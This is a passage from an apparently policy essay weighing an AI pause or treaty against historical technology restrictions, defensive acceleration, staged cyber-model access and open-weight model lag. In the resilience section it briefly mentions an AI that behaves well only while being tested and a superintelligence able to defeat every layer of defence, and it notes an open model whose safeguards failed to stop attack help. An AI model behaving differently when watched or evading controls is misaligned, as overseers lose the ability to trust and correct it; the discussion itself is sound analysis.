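All the timing models above assume that the transition risk falls while people wait. A pause could also raise that risk if unused hardware and algorithms accumulated during it and AI then advanced suddenly. Bostrom points out that people would have no chance to adapt to weaker, intermediate systems or learn from their failures. In the extreme case, the pause would last until ordinary consumer hardware could run superintelligence, and nobody could control who built it.

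Suppose the computing power a company can buy for a given sum, allowing for better algorithms, grows fourfold each year. After a two-year pause, the first training run could be 16 times as large as the last one before the pause. Without the pause, developers would have done at least one run of intermediate size and might have noticed a problem then.

The simplified timing model can include this effect by letting unused hardware raise the transition risk, while safety research still lowers it by 20 per cent a year.

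| Yearly rise in risk from unused hardware | Best wait | Chance that an average living person sees a successful launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5 years | 74% |
| 5% | 8.4 years | 70% |
| 15% | 8.1 years | 54% |
| 17.5% or more | Launch now | 50% |

If only a moderate amount of hardware accumulates during a pause, most of the benefit of waiting remains. Accumulation defeats the purpose of the pause only if it cancels nearly all the safety progress. Showing that some hardware would accumulate is therefore not enough to argue against a pause, and both supporters and opponents would need to compare the rate of accumulation with the rate of safety progress.

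The accumulation may be slower during a pause than in normal times. Companies buy chips partly to train more profitable systems, so a credible pause would weaken their reason to invest, and algorithms would probably improve more slowly without large training runs. But companies would still want chips to run their existing models, and if they expected the pause to be short, they might stockpile hardware to use when it ended.

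Governments could also prevent the jump by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps when the pause ends, with tests after each step, so that developers still build the intermediate systems. This works only if governments can still enforce the limit while the unused hardware exists, and companies with idle data centres would press for larger steps. A treaty that also limited chip production would reduce the stock of unused hardware, but it would require more intrusive enforcement and leave fewer chips for medicine and other uses.

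The danger of a jump also depends on when the pause happens. If training halts several years before anyone can build superintelligence, hardware has plenty of time to accumulate, and researchers have only weaker systems to study. Bostrom prefers a brief pause once the capability exists but before developers deploy it at full scale. Less hardware would build up in a few months than in several years, but developers would have to contain a system that already exists and keep anyone from stealing it throughout the pause.

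## What past technology restrictions prevented and what they cost

Nobody can check the timing models against experience, because nobody has launched or banned a superintelligence. But governments have restricted many other technologies and have often let dangerous ones spread for decades. Researchers have estimated how many people died because governments were too strict in some cases and too slow in others.

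### Nuclear shutdowns in Japan and Germany

Nuclear power supplied over 30 per cent of Japan's electricity before the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011. By May 2012 every reactor in the country had stopped. Power companies burned imported coal, gas and oil instead, which cost more. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examined whether higher electricity prices killed people by leading them to heat their homes less.

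The study compared monthly electricity prices and deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014. Prices generally rose fastest in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. They rose by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region, where reactors had produced 28 per cent of the electricity, and by 15 per cent in the Chugoku region, where reactors had produced 3 per cent. The comparison somewhat resembles an experiment, because each region's reliance on nuclear power predated the 2011 Fukushima accident and the government had to approve every price rise.

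A price rise of 10 per cent cut household electricity use by about 3 per cent. Freezing weather increased deaths, mostly from heart disease and strokes, and did so more when electricity was expensive. Neidell and colleagues attribute about 320 deaths a year in these cities to the higher prices, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. They also cite He and Tanaka, who linked Japan's energy-saving campaigns to further deaths in hot weather.

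Neidell and colleagues conclude that higher prices killed more people than the accident did. For the accident, they cite estimates of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and 1,232 from the evacuation, a total of 1,362. They attribute slightly fewer deaths, 1,280, to higher prices in the 21 cities they studied. Their conclusion therefore depends on extending the result to the rest of Japan, which gives over 4,500 deaths. The 21 cities contain only 28 per cent of the population, and winters vary greatly between regions. The sample's city in Hokkaido has about 2,000 freezing hours a year, compared with about 30 in its cities in Kansai.

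The comparison also leaves out the shutdown's purpose, which was to prevent another accident. The deaths at Fukushima would have occurred whether or not other reactors kept running. To judge the shutdown, an analyst would have to estimate how many people later accidents would have killed without it, which Neidell and colleagues don't attempt. Most of the deaths from the Fukushima accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution.

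In 2011 Germany closed almost half its nuclear reactors at once and scheduled the rest to close by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, a working paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), puts the cost at about $12 billion a year. More than 70 per cent of this came from deaths caused by air pollution, because coal-fired plants replaced much of the lost electricity. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the paper's figure of 1,100 excess deaths a year.

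The peer-reviewed version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, lower than the working paper's estimate. Jarvis and his co-authors used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate which plants would have run without the phase-out. The study's main weakness is that nobody observed that alternative. The researchers also estimated the number of deaths from pollution and converted them into money. The working paper's figures imply a value of at least $7.6 million per death.

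The phase-out could still have been worthwhile if the accident it prevented was likely or costly enough. If a major accident would cost Germany €500 billion, an invented figure, a phase-out costing €3 billion a year would have to remove a 0.6 per cent yearly chance of one to break even, or about one accident every 170 years. At €8 billion a year, it would have to remove a 1.6 per cent chance, or about one every 60 years. Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger to think the phase-out worth its cost.

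Both studies are about closing existing reactors, which are cheap to run. They are much weaker evidence against refusing to build new ones, because those are expensive to build.

### Golden Rice and the approval of drugs

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Many poor children get too little vitamin A, which can blind or kill them. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade by not approving the rice.

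Wesseler and Zilberman also used the delay to estimate what the government thought approval would cost. Even with the option value of waiting included, a delay of about ten years makes sense only if the government believed that cost was at least $199 million a year. They treat this figure as a measure of the political power of the rice's opponents.

The estimate of 1.4 million lost years of healthy life in India assumes that farmers could have planted the rice from the early 2000s. But the first version contained little beta-carotene, and scientists announced a much richer one only in 2005. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied the project in the Philippines, argued in 2016 that the delay there came mainly from difficulty breeding a variety that yielded well. The harm attributable to regulation therefore depends heavily on how much of the delay it caused. If it caused only three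 of the ten years of delay in India, it would be responsible for roughly 420,000 lost years of healthy life, which is still a very large harm.

Drug regulators face the same two risks many times a year, which makes their record easier to study. They can approve a useless drug or reject a good one. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahideh Montazerhodjat asked whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is too strict or too lax. By convention, a trial should have no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of making a useless drug look effective. Isakov and her co-authors used data on the harm each disease does to find the limit that would minimise the expected harm from both errors.

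For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was about 25 per cent, ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was a little over 1 per cent. The usual threshold was therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. These results depend on the assumption that a new drug is as likely to work as not, and on estimates of how much harm a useless drug does. They also treat the supply of drugs as fixed, although a looser standard might encourage companies to test weaker ones.

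### What waiting cost in the case of asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) collects cases of governments acting too late. Asbestos is one of the best documented. A British factory inspector warned about the dust in 1898, and in 1906 a French report described about 50 deaths among workers at an asbestos textile factory. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931. Researchers established that asbestos was linked to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in about 1960. The Netherlands did not ban asbestos until 1993.

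The agency cites a Dutch estimate of what the Netherlands would have gained by banning asbestos in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven. The Dutch government expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030, and a 1965 ban would have spared about 34,000 of them. It would also have saved about €19 billion of the €30 billion expected cost of cleaning up buildings and compensating victims.

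This is about 1,200 victims for each year of delay, in a country of 12 to 15 million people. Neidell and colleagues estimate that Japan's shutdown caused about 1,100 deaths a year in a population of nearly 130 million. Relative to population, the Dutch delay therefore did roughly ten times as much damage each year as Japan's shutdown.

The Dutch estimate assumes that a ban in 1965 would have worked and that the substitutes would have been safe. Asbestos slowed fires and lined car brakes, so an early ban would have had some countervailing risks, but it is hard to imagine them adding up to anything like 34,000 victims. A more serious problem is that the agency chose asbestos because everyone now knows that governments acted too late. Nuclear power and Golden Rice are equally convenient examples for people who think governments are too cautious. To find out whether governments more often act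 too late or too cautiously, researchers would need a way of choosing cases that doesn't favor either answer.

### How many alarms were false?

When the European Environment Agency was preparing its 2001 report, the editors asked industry representatives for cases of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then searched for such cases themselves in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the agency's second volume of *Late Lessons*, describes the work in more detail.

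The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from four works by critics of regulation. They then compared each claim with scientific reviews, starting with those by international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO).

A case counted as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. The next table shows how many cases received each verdict.

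| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

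Only two of the four false positives involved a restriction on a product. In 1977 American officials required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism behind these cancers probably did not apply to humans. In 1968 officials withdrew permission to sterilise canned bacon with radiation after some animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved no further uses until 1983, two years after a WHO review found irradiated food safe.

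The other two false positives were active measures against threats that did not arrive as expected. In 1971 the American government had farmers plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned as severely as the year before. In 1976 it tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after an outbreak at an army base. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because vaccinated people were more likely to develop a rare nerve disease. By then there were reports of 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths. The flu never came back. A government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but officials rejected this because they thought distribution would take too long.

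Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that there is good reason to distrust lists of supposed false alarms, including those that opponents of AI limits compile. Critics of regulation had every reason to choose their best examples, yet at least 28 of the 88 they chose turned out to involve real dangers.

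But the list can't show how often regulators are wrong, because it is a sample of complaints rather than of regulations. Four false positives out of 88 is about 5 per cent, but the figure would be 41 per cent if all 32 disputed cases also turned out to be false positives. The list would also miss many mistaken restrictions. If a rule discourages a company from developing a new medicine, nobody learns that the medicine would have worked, so no critic can write about it.

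In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argues that the reviewers classified risks as "real" on weak grounds, for example because nobody had identified a safe dose or because regulators had assumed the worst in their calculations. Even an imaginary risk could meet such criteria, which might explain why the reviewers found so few false positives. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that there were few false positives.

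Hansen and Tickner also count a restriction as a false positive only if the danger did not exist. This leaves out restrictions against real dangers that did more harm than good, and it would be useful to know how common those are when designing an AI treaty. Nuclear reactors can melt down, so Germany's phase-out would not count even if it caused far more deaths than it prevented. Hansen and Tickner reject the claim that American regulators overreacted to nuclear power, partly because critics had ignored waste and construction costs. Those are relevant, but so are the deaths from coal smoke.

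### The dispute over side effects

*The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2008) reviewed cases in which precautions had supposedly created new risks. The paper was part of an exchange in the *Journal of Risk Research*. Its cases include air bags, fuel-economy standards, advice on eating fish, and restrictions on pesticides, and several come from the book *Risk vs. Risk*.

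Hansen and colleagues concluded that only a few of the cases were real risk–risk tradeoffs. In some of the others, the new risk never appeared. In many, a safer alternative was available when regulators made the decision, or regulators could have found one by looking or by consulting more people. Hansen and colleagues therefore reject such tradeoffs as an argument against the precautionary principle, but they still want regulators to look for and reduce them.

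Graham and Wiener (2008), the editors of *Risk vs. Risk*, replied in a comment, *The precautionary principle and risk--risk tradeoffs*. Hansen and Tickner (2008) responded in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective*, and Graham and Wiener (2008) ended the exchange with a rejoinder, *Empirical evidence for risk-risk tradeoffs*. The rejoinder's references include a study of harmful drug reactions in hospitals, an American review of fuel-economy standards, and WHO guidance on using the insecticide DDT against malaria.

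Technology restrictions can have large side effects. A 2002 National Research Council review of fuel-economy standards concluded that smaller and lighter cars had probably caused between 1,300 and 2,600 extra deaths on American roads in 1993. Two committee members dissented, arguing that the evidence did not support this estimate. Many countries have banned DDT on farms, but WHO recommends spraying small amounts of it inside houses where malaria is common.

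Much of the disagreement depends on whether an avoidable side effect counts as a tradeoff. Carmakers could have saved petrol with better engines instead of lighter bodies, so Hansen and colleagues attribute the deaths to a poorly designed standard. But Graham and Wiener had always recommended looking for such options, which they call risk-superior. Both sides therefore agree that regulators should look for side effects and ways to avoid them. They disagree about how serious side effects are in practice, which depends on how often regulators actually take the better option, because an avoidable side effect kills just as many people if nobody avoids it.

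Regulators did take the better option with nitrites. In the late 1970s, American officials considered banning these preservatives from meat because they can form substances that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. According to Hansen and Tickner, the government instead reduced the permitted amount and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar substance, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after inspections began, nearly all bacon was free of detectable carcinogens of this kind, with no loss of protection against botulism.

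Given this record, if critics of an AI treaty point to a side effect, its supporters should have to name a safer treaty design that would avoid it and explain why governments would adopt that design. For example, a treaty that limited general-purpose systems but allowed specialised medical AI might avoid some deaths from delayed treatments. But negotiators would have to agree on that exception, and inspectors would have to be able to tell the two kinds of system apart.

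### How long past restraint lasted

Barnett fears that governments would keep extending an AI pause. The table below shows what happened to five earlier technology restrictions, some of which began as pauses.

| Restraint | Began | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant-DNA experiments | July 1974 | 7 months | Scientists replaced it with safety rules |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research | October 2014 | 3 years 2 months | Officials replaced it with case-by-case review |
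| New approvals of GM crops in the European Union | October 1998 | 5 years 7 months | Imports resumed, but cultivation hardly did |
| Japan's nuclear reactors | 2011–12 | Over 3 years for most reactors | Some reactors restarted |
| Germany's nuclear reactors | March 2011 | Permanent | The last reactors closed in April 2023 |

**Recombinant DNA.** In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria, and calling for an international meeting. The participants met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their safety measures to the danger of each experiment. The American government issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and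 began relaxing them within a few years, as experience suggested the risks were small.

This pause was easy to end because it covered only a few kinds of experiment, the scientists who began it wanted to do those experiments, and their letter proposed a meeting to reconsider it. They could also replace the pause with sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The pause gave them time to design these safeguards, but they learned that the dangers were smaller than they had feared mainly by experimenting under the new rules. This fits Gans's argument that people often have to use a technology to learn about it. The pause probably did little harm, since American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria as early as 1982.

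In **gain-of-function research**, some virologists alter viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous, to study how pandemics start. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on some of this work, but it lasted about a year. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. It lifted the halt in December 2017 and introduced a review of individual projects. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

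Both earlier pauses ended, which suggests that governments will sometimes lift restrictions on something frightening. But the 60-day pause lasted about six times as long as planned, and the later return of restrictions shows that the dispute was not settled. The funding halt left privately funded laboratories and other countries free to continue, so it was much less complete than an international AI pause would be.

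From October 1998 the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops. Several member states announced that they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing, but the EU never passed a law imposing the halt. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, and a panel later found that the EU had caused undue delay in approvals. In May 2004, after the new rules had come into force, the European Commission approved the import of a GM sweet maize.

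By that measure the halt lasted less than six years, but for European farmers it has hardly ended. The Commission approved a modified potato for cultivation in 2010, but its maker withdrew it from the market two years later, and a court annulled the approval in 2013. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban the cultivation of modified crops on their own territory, and more than half of them soon did so. Governments might similarly lift an AI pause formally but leave in place approval rules that few developers could satisfy, as Barnett expects.

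**Nuclear power.** Germany's phase-out is the hardest of the five to reverse because its operators have been dismantling the closed reactors. Japan kept most of its reactors intact. Two ran from mid-2012 until September 2013, and the first reactor to meet the new safety rules restarted in August 2015. By the end of 2025, 14 of the 33 usable reactors had restarted. Local opposition, lawsuits and the cost of upgrades held back many of the others. Political decisions can also change, as in Sweden, where voters chose in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, but in 2010 parliament allowed companies to replace old reactors.

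The restraints that ended within a few years had safety rules or a review process ready to replace them, and researchers who were eager to resume. The longer ones depended on public opposition that new evidence did little to change. In Germany, the closures also destroyed the means of restarting. A temporary AI agreement is therefore more likely to end if it names the rules that will follow it and lets developers keep their data centres and research teams. But keeping them also makes a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely when the pause ends, so negotiators would have to allow larger training runs gradually.

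Two of the five restraints effectively lasted more than ten years, if the slow return of GM cultivation counts, and Japan's partly did. That share is within the 10 to 50 per cent chance of a long halt that Barnett estimates, but five famous cases can't confirm the estimate. People remember long disputes better than pauses that ended without trouble.

### What carries over to AI

The best-supported lesson from these cases is that restrictions can kill people in indirect, ordinary ways. Few Japanese voters who opposed nuclear power were thinking about the price of winter heating. An AI treaty could also do much of its damage outside the AI industry, for example by delaying better diagnostic tools for hospitals. Governments could collect data on such effects from the start, instead of years afterwards as Neidell and colleagues did.

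The harm from a restriction also depended on what people used instead. Germany's reactor closures were deadly because coal plants replaced the reactors. Losing irradiated food mattered much less because producers could prevent contamination through better hygiene. If a treaty froze AI at its current level, people would rely on existing AI systems and human experts. The loss would be small for work those systems already do well and much larger where people were counting on a breakthrough.

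Almost all these restrictions were national or regional, which made them easier to get around but also easier to evaluate. German households could import electricity, and gain-of-function research could continue abroad. In the 1970s, Soviet scientists secretly worked on genetically altered weapons while their Western colleagues were agreeing on safety rules. A worldwide AI limit with good inspections would be harder to get around. But countries that kept using a technology gave the others evidence about its effects, and Europeans could see how GM crops performed in America. Under a worldwide halt, no country could provide such evidence about the benefits or dangers of new AI systems.

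The comparison with AI is weakest on the size of the possible harm. Asbestos killed tens of thousands of people in the Netherlands alone, but governments could count the victims, ban the material and pay compensation. None of these technologies threatened human extinction, although a pandemic that started in a laboratory could have killed millions. The record of past alarms can't include a false negative that killed everyone, because no one would be left to record it.

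A high rate of false alarms would therefore not be enough reason to reject limits on AI. Suppose nine out of ten past warnings had been wrong, and the warning about superintelligence were no more reliable. The simple break-even rule would still favour restriction if the possible harm were more than nine times the lost benefit. The harm from extinction could easily exceed that if restriction only delayed AI's benefits by a few years.

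These cases also give little support to critics who fear tyranny. No regulator of food, crops or reactors went on to seize power, which is mildly reassuring about ordinary licensing and safety rules. But none of those regulators had to search the world for secret computing centres or controlled a technology that could replace an army. If AI is too different from asbestos for its short record to show that a launch would be safe, it is also too different from food for the history of food regulation to show that a worldwide inspectorate would be harmless.

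## Whether restrictions hold back defensive technology

A restriction can also do harm by keeping protective tools from people who need them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that the US government once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government argued that encryption would help criminals communicate out of reach of the police. Court rulings and executive decisions later removed the limits, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

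Critics expect AI limits to repeat this mistake. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair them, and one that can analyze viruses can help researchers design vaccines. If governments stop people from building or using such models, people lose that protection, while attackers who ignore the rules may keep their tools.

### Putting protective technology first

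In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", under which governments and funders would slow the technologies that most threaten humanity and speed up those that protect it. Even if nobody can permanently prevent a dangerous technology, people can often influence which technologies arrive before it. A vaccine that is ready a year before an engineered virus appears could save millions of people who would die if the vaccine came a year after the virus.

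*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) uses clean energy as its model and distinguishes safety, defensive and substitute technologies. In AI, a reliable test for deception would make the systems safer, a program that repairs software would defend against people who misuse AI, and a narrow medical model might substitute for a general one. Differential technology development works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. The paper finds that both are sometimes possible, and it offers the idea as a way to generate policies that still need a fuller assessment.

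*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers delaying all risky technologies together, but doubts that countries could coordinate well enough. It still favours delaying AI alone for a time, because it regards AI as probably the largest single danger. It opposes a delay of centuries, because other inventions, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, would eventually add more danger each year than safety research removed.

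Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, emphasised speeding up defence in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. His "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, covers protection against cyberattacks, disease, physical attack and disinformation. He also argues that people need less central authority to keep them safe where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland. If clean indoor air and fast vaccines could stop an engineered epidemic, governments would have less reason to watch every biologist, and the prospect of that kind of surveillance is what made Bostrom's vulnerable world so alarming. But in a 2025 follow-up Buterin also suggested, as a fallback, building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

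The main difficulty with both proposals is that the same system can often be used for attack and defence. An air filter can't hurt anyone, so governments can safely promote it. But a model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and its developer cannot speed up defence alone. In such cases, the developer can control only the order in which people get access.

It is also unclear whether slowing AI would give defenders more time or deprive them of useful tools. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to scale up a new technology, includes both the value of learning and the value of time to prepare. In the model, a harmful technology becomes safe at some rate as people develop vaccines, safety methods or laws, and that rate never rises as the technology spreads. This assumption suits harms that get harder to contain with scale. But if people would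 use AI to build the defences, the rate might rise with scale, and a limit would then delay the defences as well as the danger.

### Resilience or non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose newsletter Tokson was answering, make the fullest case against restricting access in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and consider a catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative. They reject non-proliferation policies, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on releasing model weights publicly.

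One argument against non-proliferation is that the knowledge needed to build AI models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become harsher every year. Another is that non-proliferation creates single points of failure. If thousands of applications depend on one licensed model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A third is that a society that has relied on keeping AI scarce has little else to protect it once somebody steals a model's weights.

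Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to keep functioning through a shock. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish advertising from fraud, so they would place defences downstream, in spam filters, browsers and staff training. They warn that if developers train models to refuse to look for software flaws, defenders lose a powerful tool while determined attackers train their own models.

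Most of the resilience measures on their list, including early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, would help whatever AI turns out to be. But they concede that open releases and wide availability could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend these measures, cautiously and with readiness to change course. Whether this risk–risk tradeoff is worth making depends on how likely superintelligence is.

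Resilience also works only if society survives the first shock. Suppose that attackers make 100 attempts a year and defences stop 99 per cent of them, so that one succeeds on average. If it shuts down a hospital's computers, people may be hurt, but the hospital recovers and others learn from it. If a single success would start a pandemic worse than any in history, a government needs to reduce the chance of even one in a year, which is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. Better defences that stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts would lower it to about 10 per cent, as would a restriction that cut the number of attempts from 100 to 10. A government has reason to use both when one success would be catastrophic, since the reductions multiply.

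The numbers are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a biological attack needs many steps after the AI has given its advice, and that defenders might stop it at any of them. Extra layers of defense would add nothing against a superintelligence that could defeat every layer. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies will not give a system important decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones, and that defenders can examine a system's internals for signs of deception. These are reasonable grounds for expecting ordinary failures to show up early, but weaker grounds for trusting a system that behaves well only because someone is testing it.

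Some people who reject the normal-technology view share its policy conclusions. *AI is not normal technology* argues that because AI is abnormal, it would be especially dangerous to slow one's own defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. This is a good objection to one country stopping alone. An international limit is supposed to bind the adversaries too, so the strength of the objection to such a limit depends on how many of them cheat or stay outside it.

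In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help briefly. They think it can gain a few months at most, which governments should use to protect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies. They also admit that governments have done little of this so far, because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many bodies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. Resilience is therefore also hard to implement, and a fair comparison with a treaty has to allow for poor implementation of both.

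### What defenders did with a head start

Cyber security is the best test of these arguments because defenders recently had a head start and there are counts of the results. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to about 50 partners that build or maintain essential software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance places these organisations in more than 15 countries. They started eight weeks after the first group.

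In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, and paying customers were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI plans looser safeguards for defenders in a separate programme called Daybreak.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that defenders with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so, most of them in the partners' own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic has an interest in such figures, but it also publishes less flattering ones about open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. The May column below comes from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*,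 and the November column comes from Anthropic's dashboard (2026). The two columns are only roughly comparable because the May figures cover Mythos Preview alone, while the November figures also include flaws that other Claude models found.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
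| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6 to only 12 per cent. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if no new reports arrived. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken, some flaws are too minor to fix and Anthropic may miss some patches.

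The main limit on fixing software flaws is the number of people available to do the work. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. According to the Atlantic Council, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants in March 2026 to help maintainers sort reports and make repairs. Companies that own their code can move much faster. Customers using Anthropic's security product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general release.

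VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, is much harsher about the project in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, well below the dashboard's 629. It also reports that maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor, with nine still to assess. These reports came from a newer service that leaves the checking to maintainers, so the rejections don't contradict the outside firms' finding that 94 per cent of the flaws they reviewed were real. VulnCheck interprets a jump in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first, but the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself recorded twice.

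VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks for only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. The flaws may be less useful to attackers than the publicity suggested, or attackers may not yet have had a tool that could exploit them. The count is consistent with both explanations, and only the second would mean that defenders' head start had protected anyone.

### How long the head start lasts

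A defender's head start ends when attackers get a similar model without safeguards, most likely one with public weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI gives less weight to the network simulations because they were few and had no active defenders.

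The lag may be longer for Mythos Preview, since AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match such an unusually large jump. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, in which Kimi K3, the best open model so far, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

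A head start of four to seven months helps only with flaws that people repair in that time. The next table assumes that an unrepaired flaw is equally likely to be repaired on any given day. The table's first repair speed is Anthropic's average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. The other two come from studies in a review by IBM and Red Hat, as reported in Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*.

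| Speed of repair | Repaired after 4 months | Repaired after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days on average | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 55 days on average (serious flaws in applications) | 89% | 98% |
| Half repaired after 358 days (third-party components) | 21% | 34% |

The first row is too optimistic for open-source software. When Anthropic gave the two-week average, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so the average can hardly include the unpatched flaws. In the last row, defenders would need a head start of more than three years to repair 90% of the flaws. A patch also protects nobody until users install it, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw.

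Staged access works well for a browser company that writes its own patches and updates its users automatically, but badly for a hospital that runs old software with components from dozens of suppliers. The hospital would benefit from more engineers as well as more time.

These figures also weaken the claim that limits on more capable models would currently hold back cyber defence. Existing models find flaws much faster than people repair them, so a model that found even more would mainly add to the backlog. The claim would be stronger if the next models could check and repair software with little human help. Anthropic's product already proposes repairs, so such models may not be far away. A limit would also have to restrain the developers of open models, or attackers would catch up with defenders whose tools had stopped improving.

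### Biology

A biological attack could spread worldwide from one release, and no one can distribute a cure as quickly as a software update. The danger from AI depends partly on whether it helps people who could not otherwise do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks that together modelled making a virus. About half could use the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025, while the rest could use only the internet.

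Four of the novices with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6 per cent), a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, which includes no benefit.

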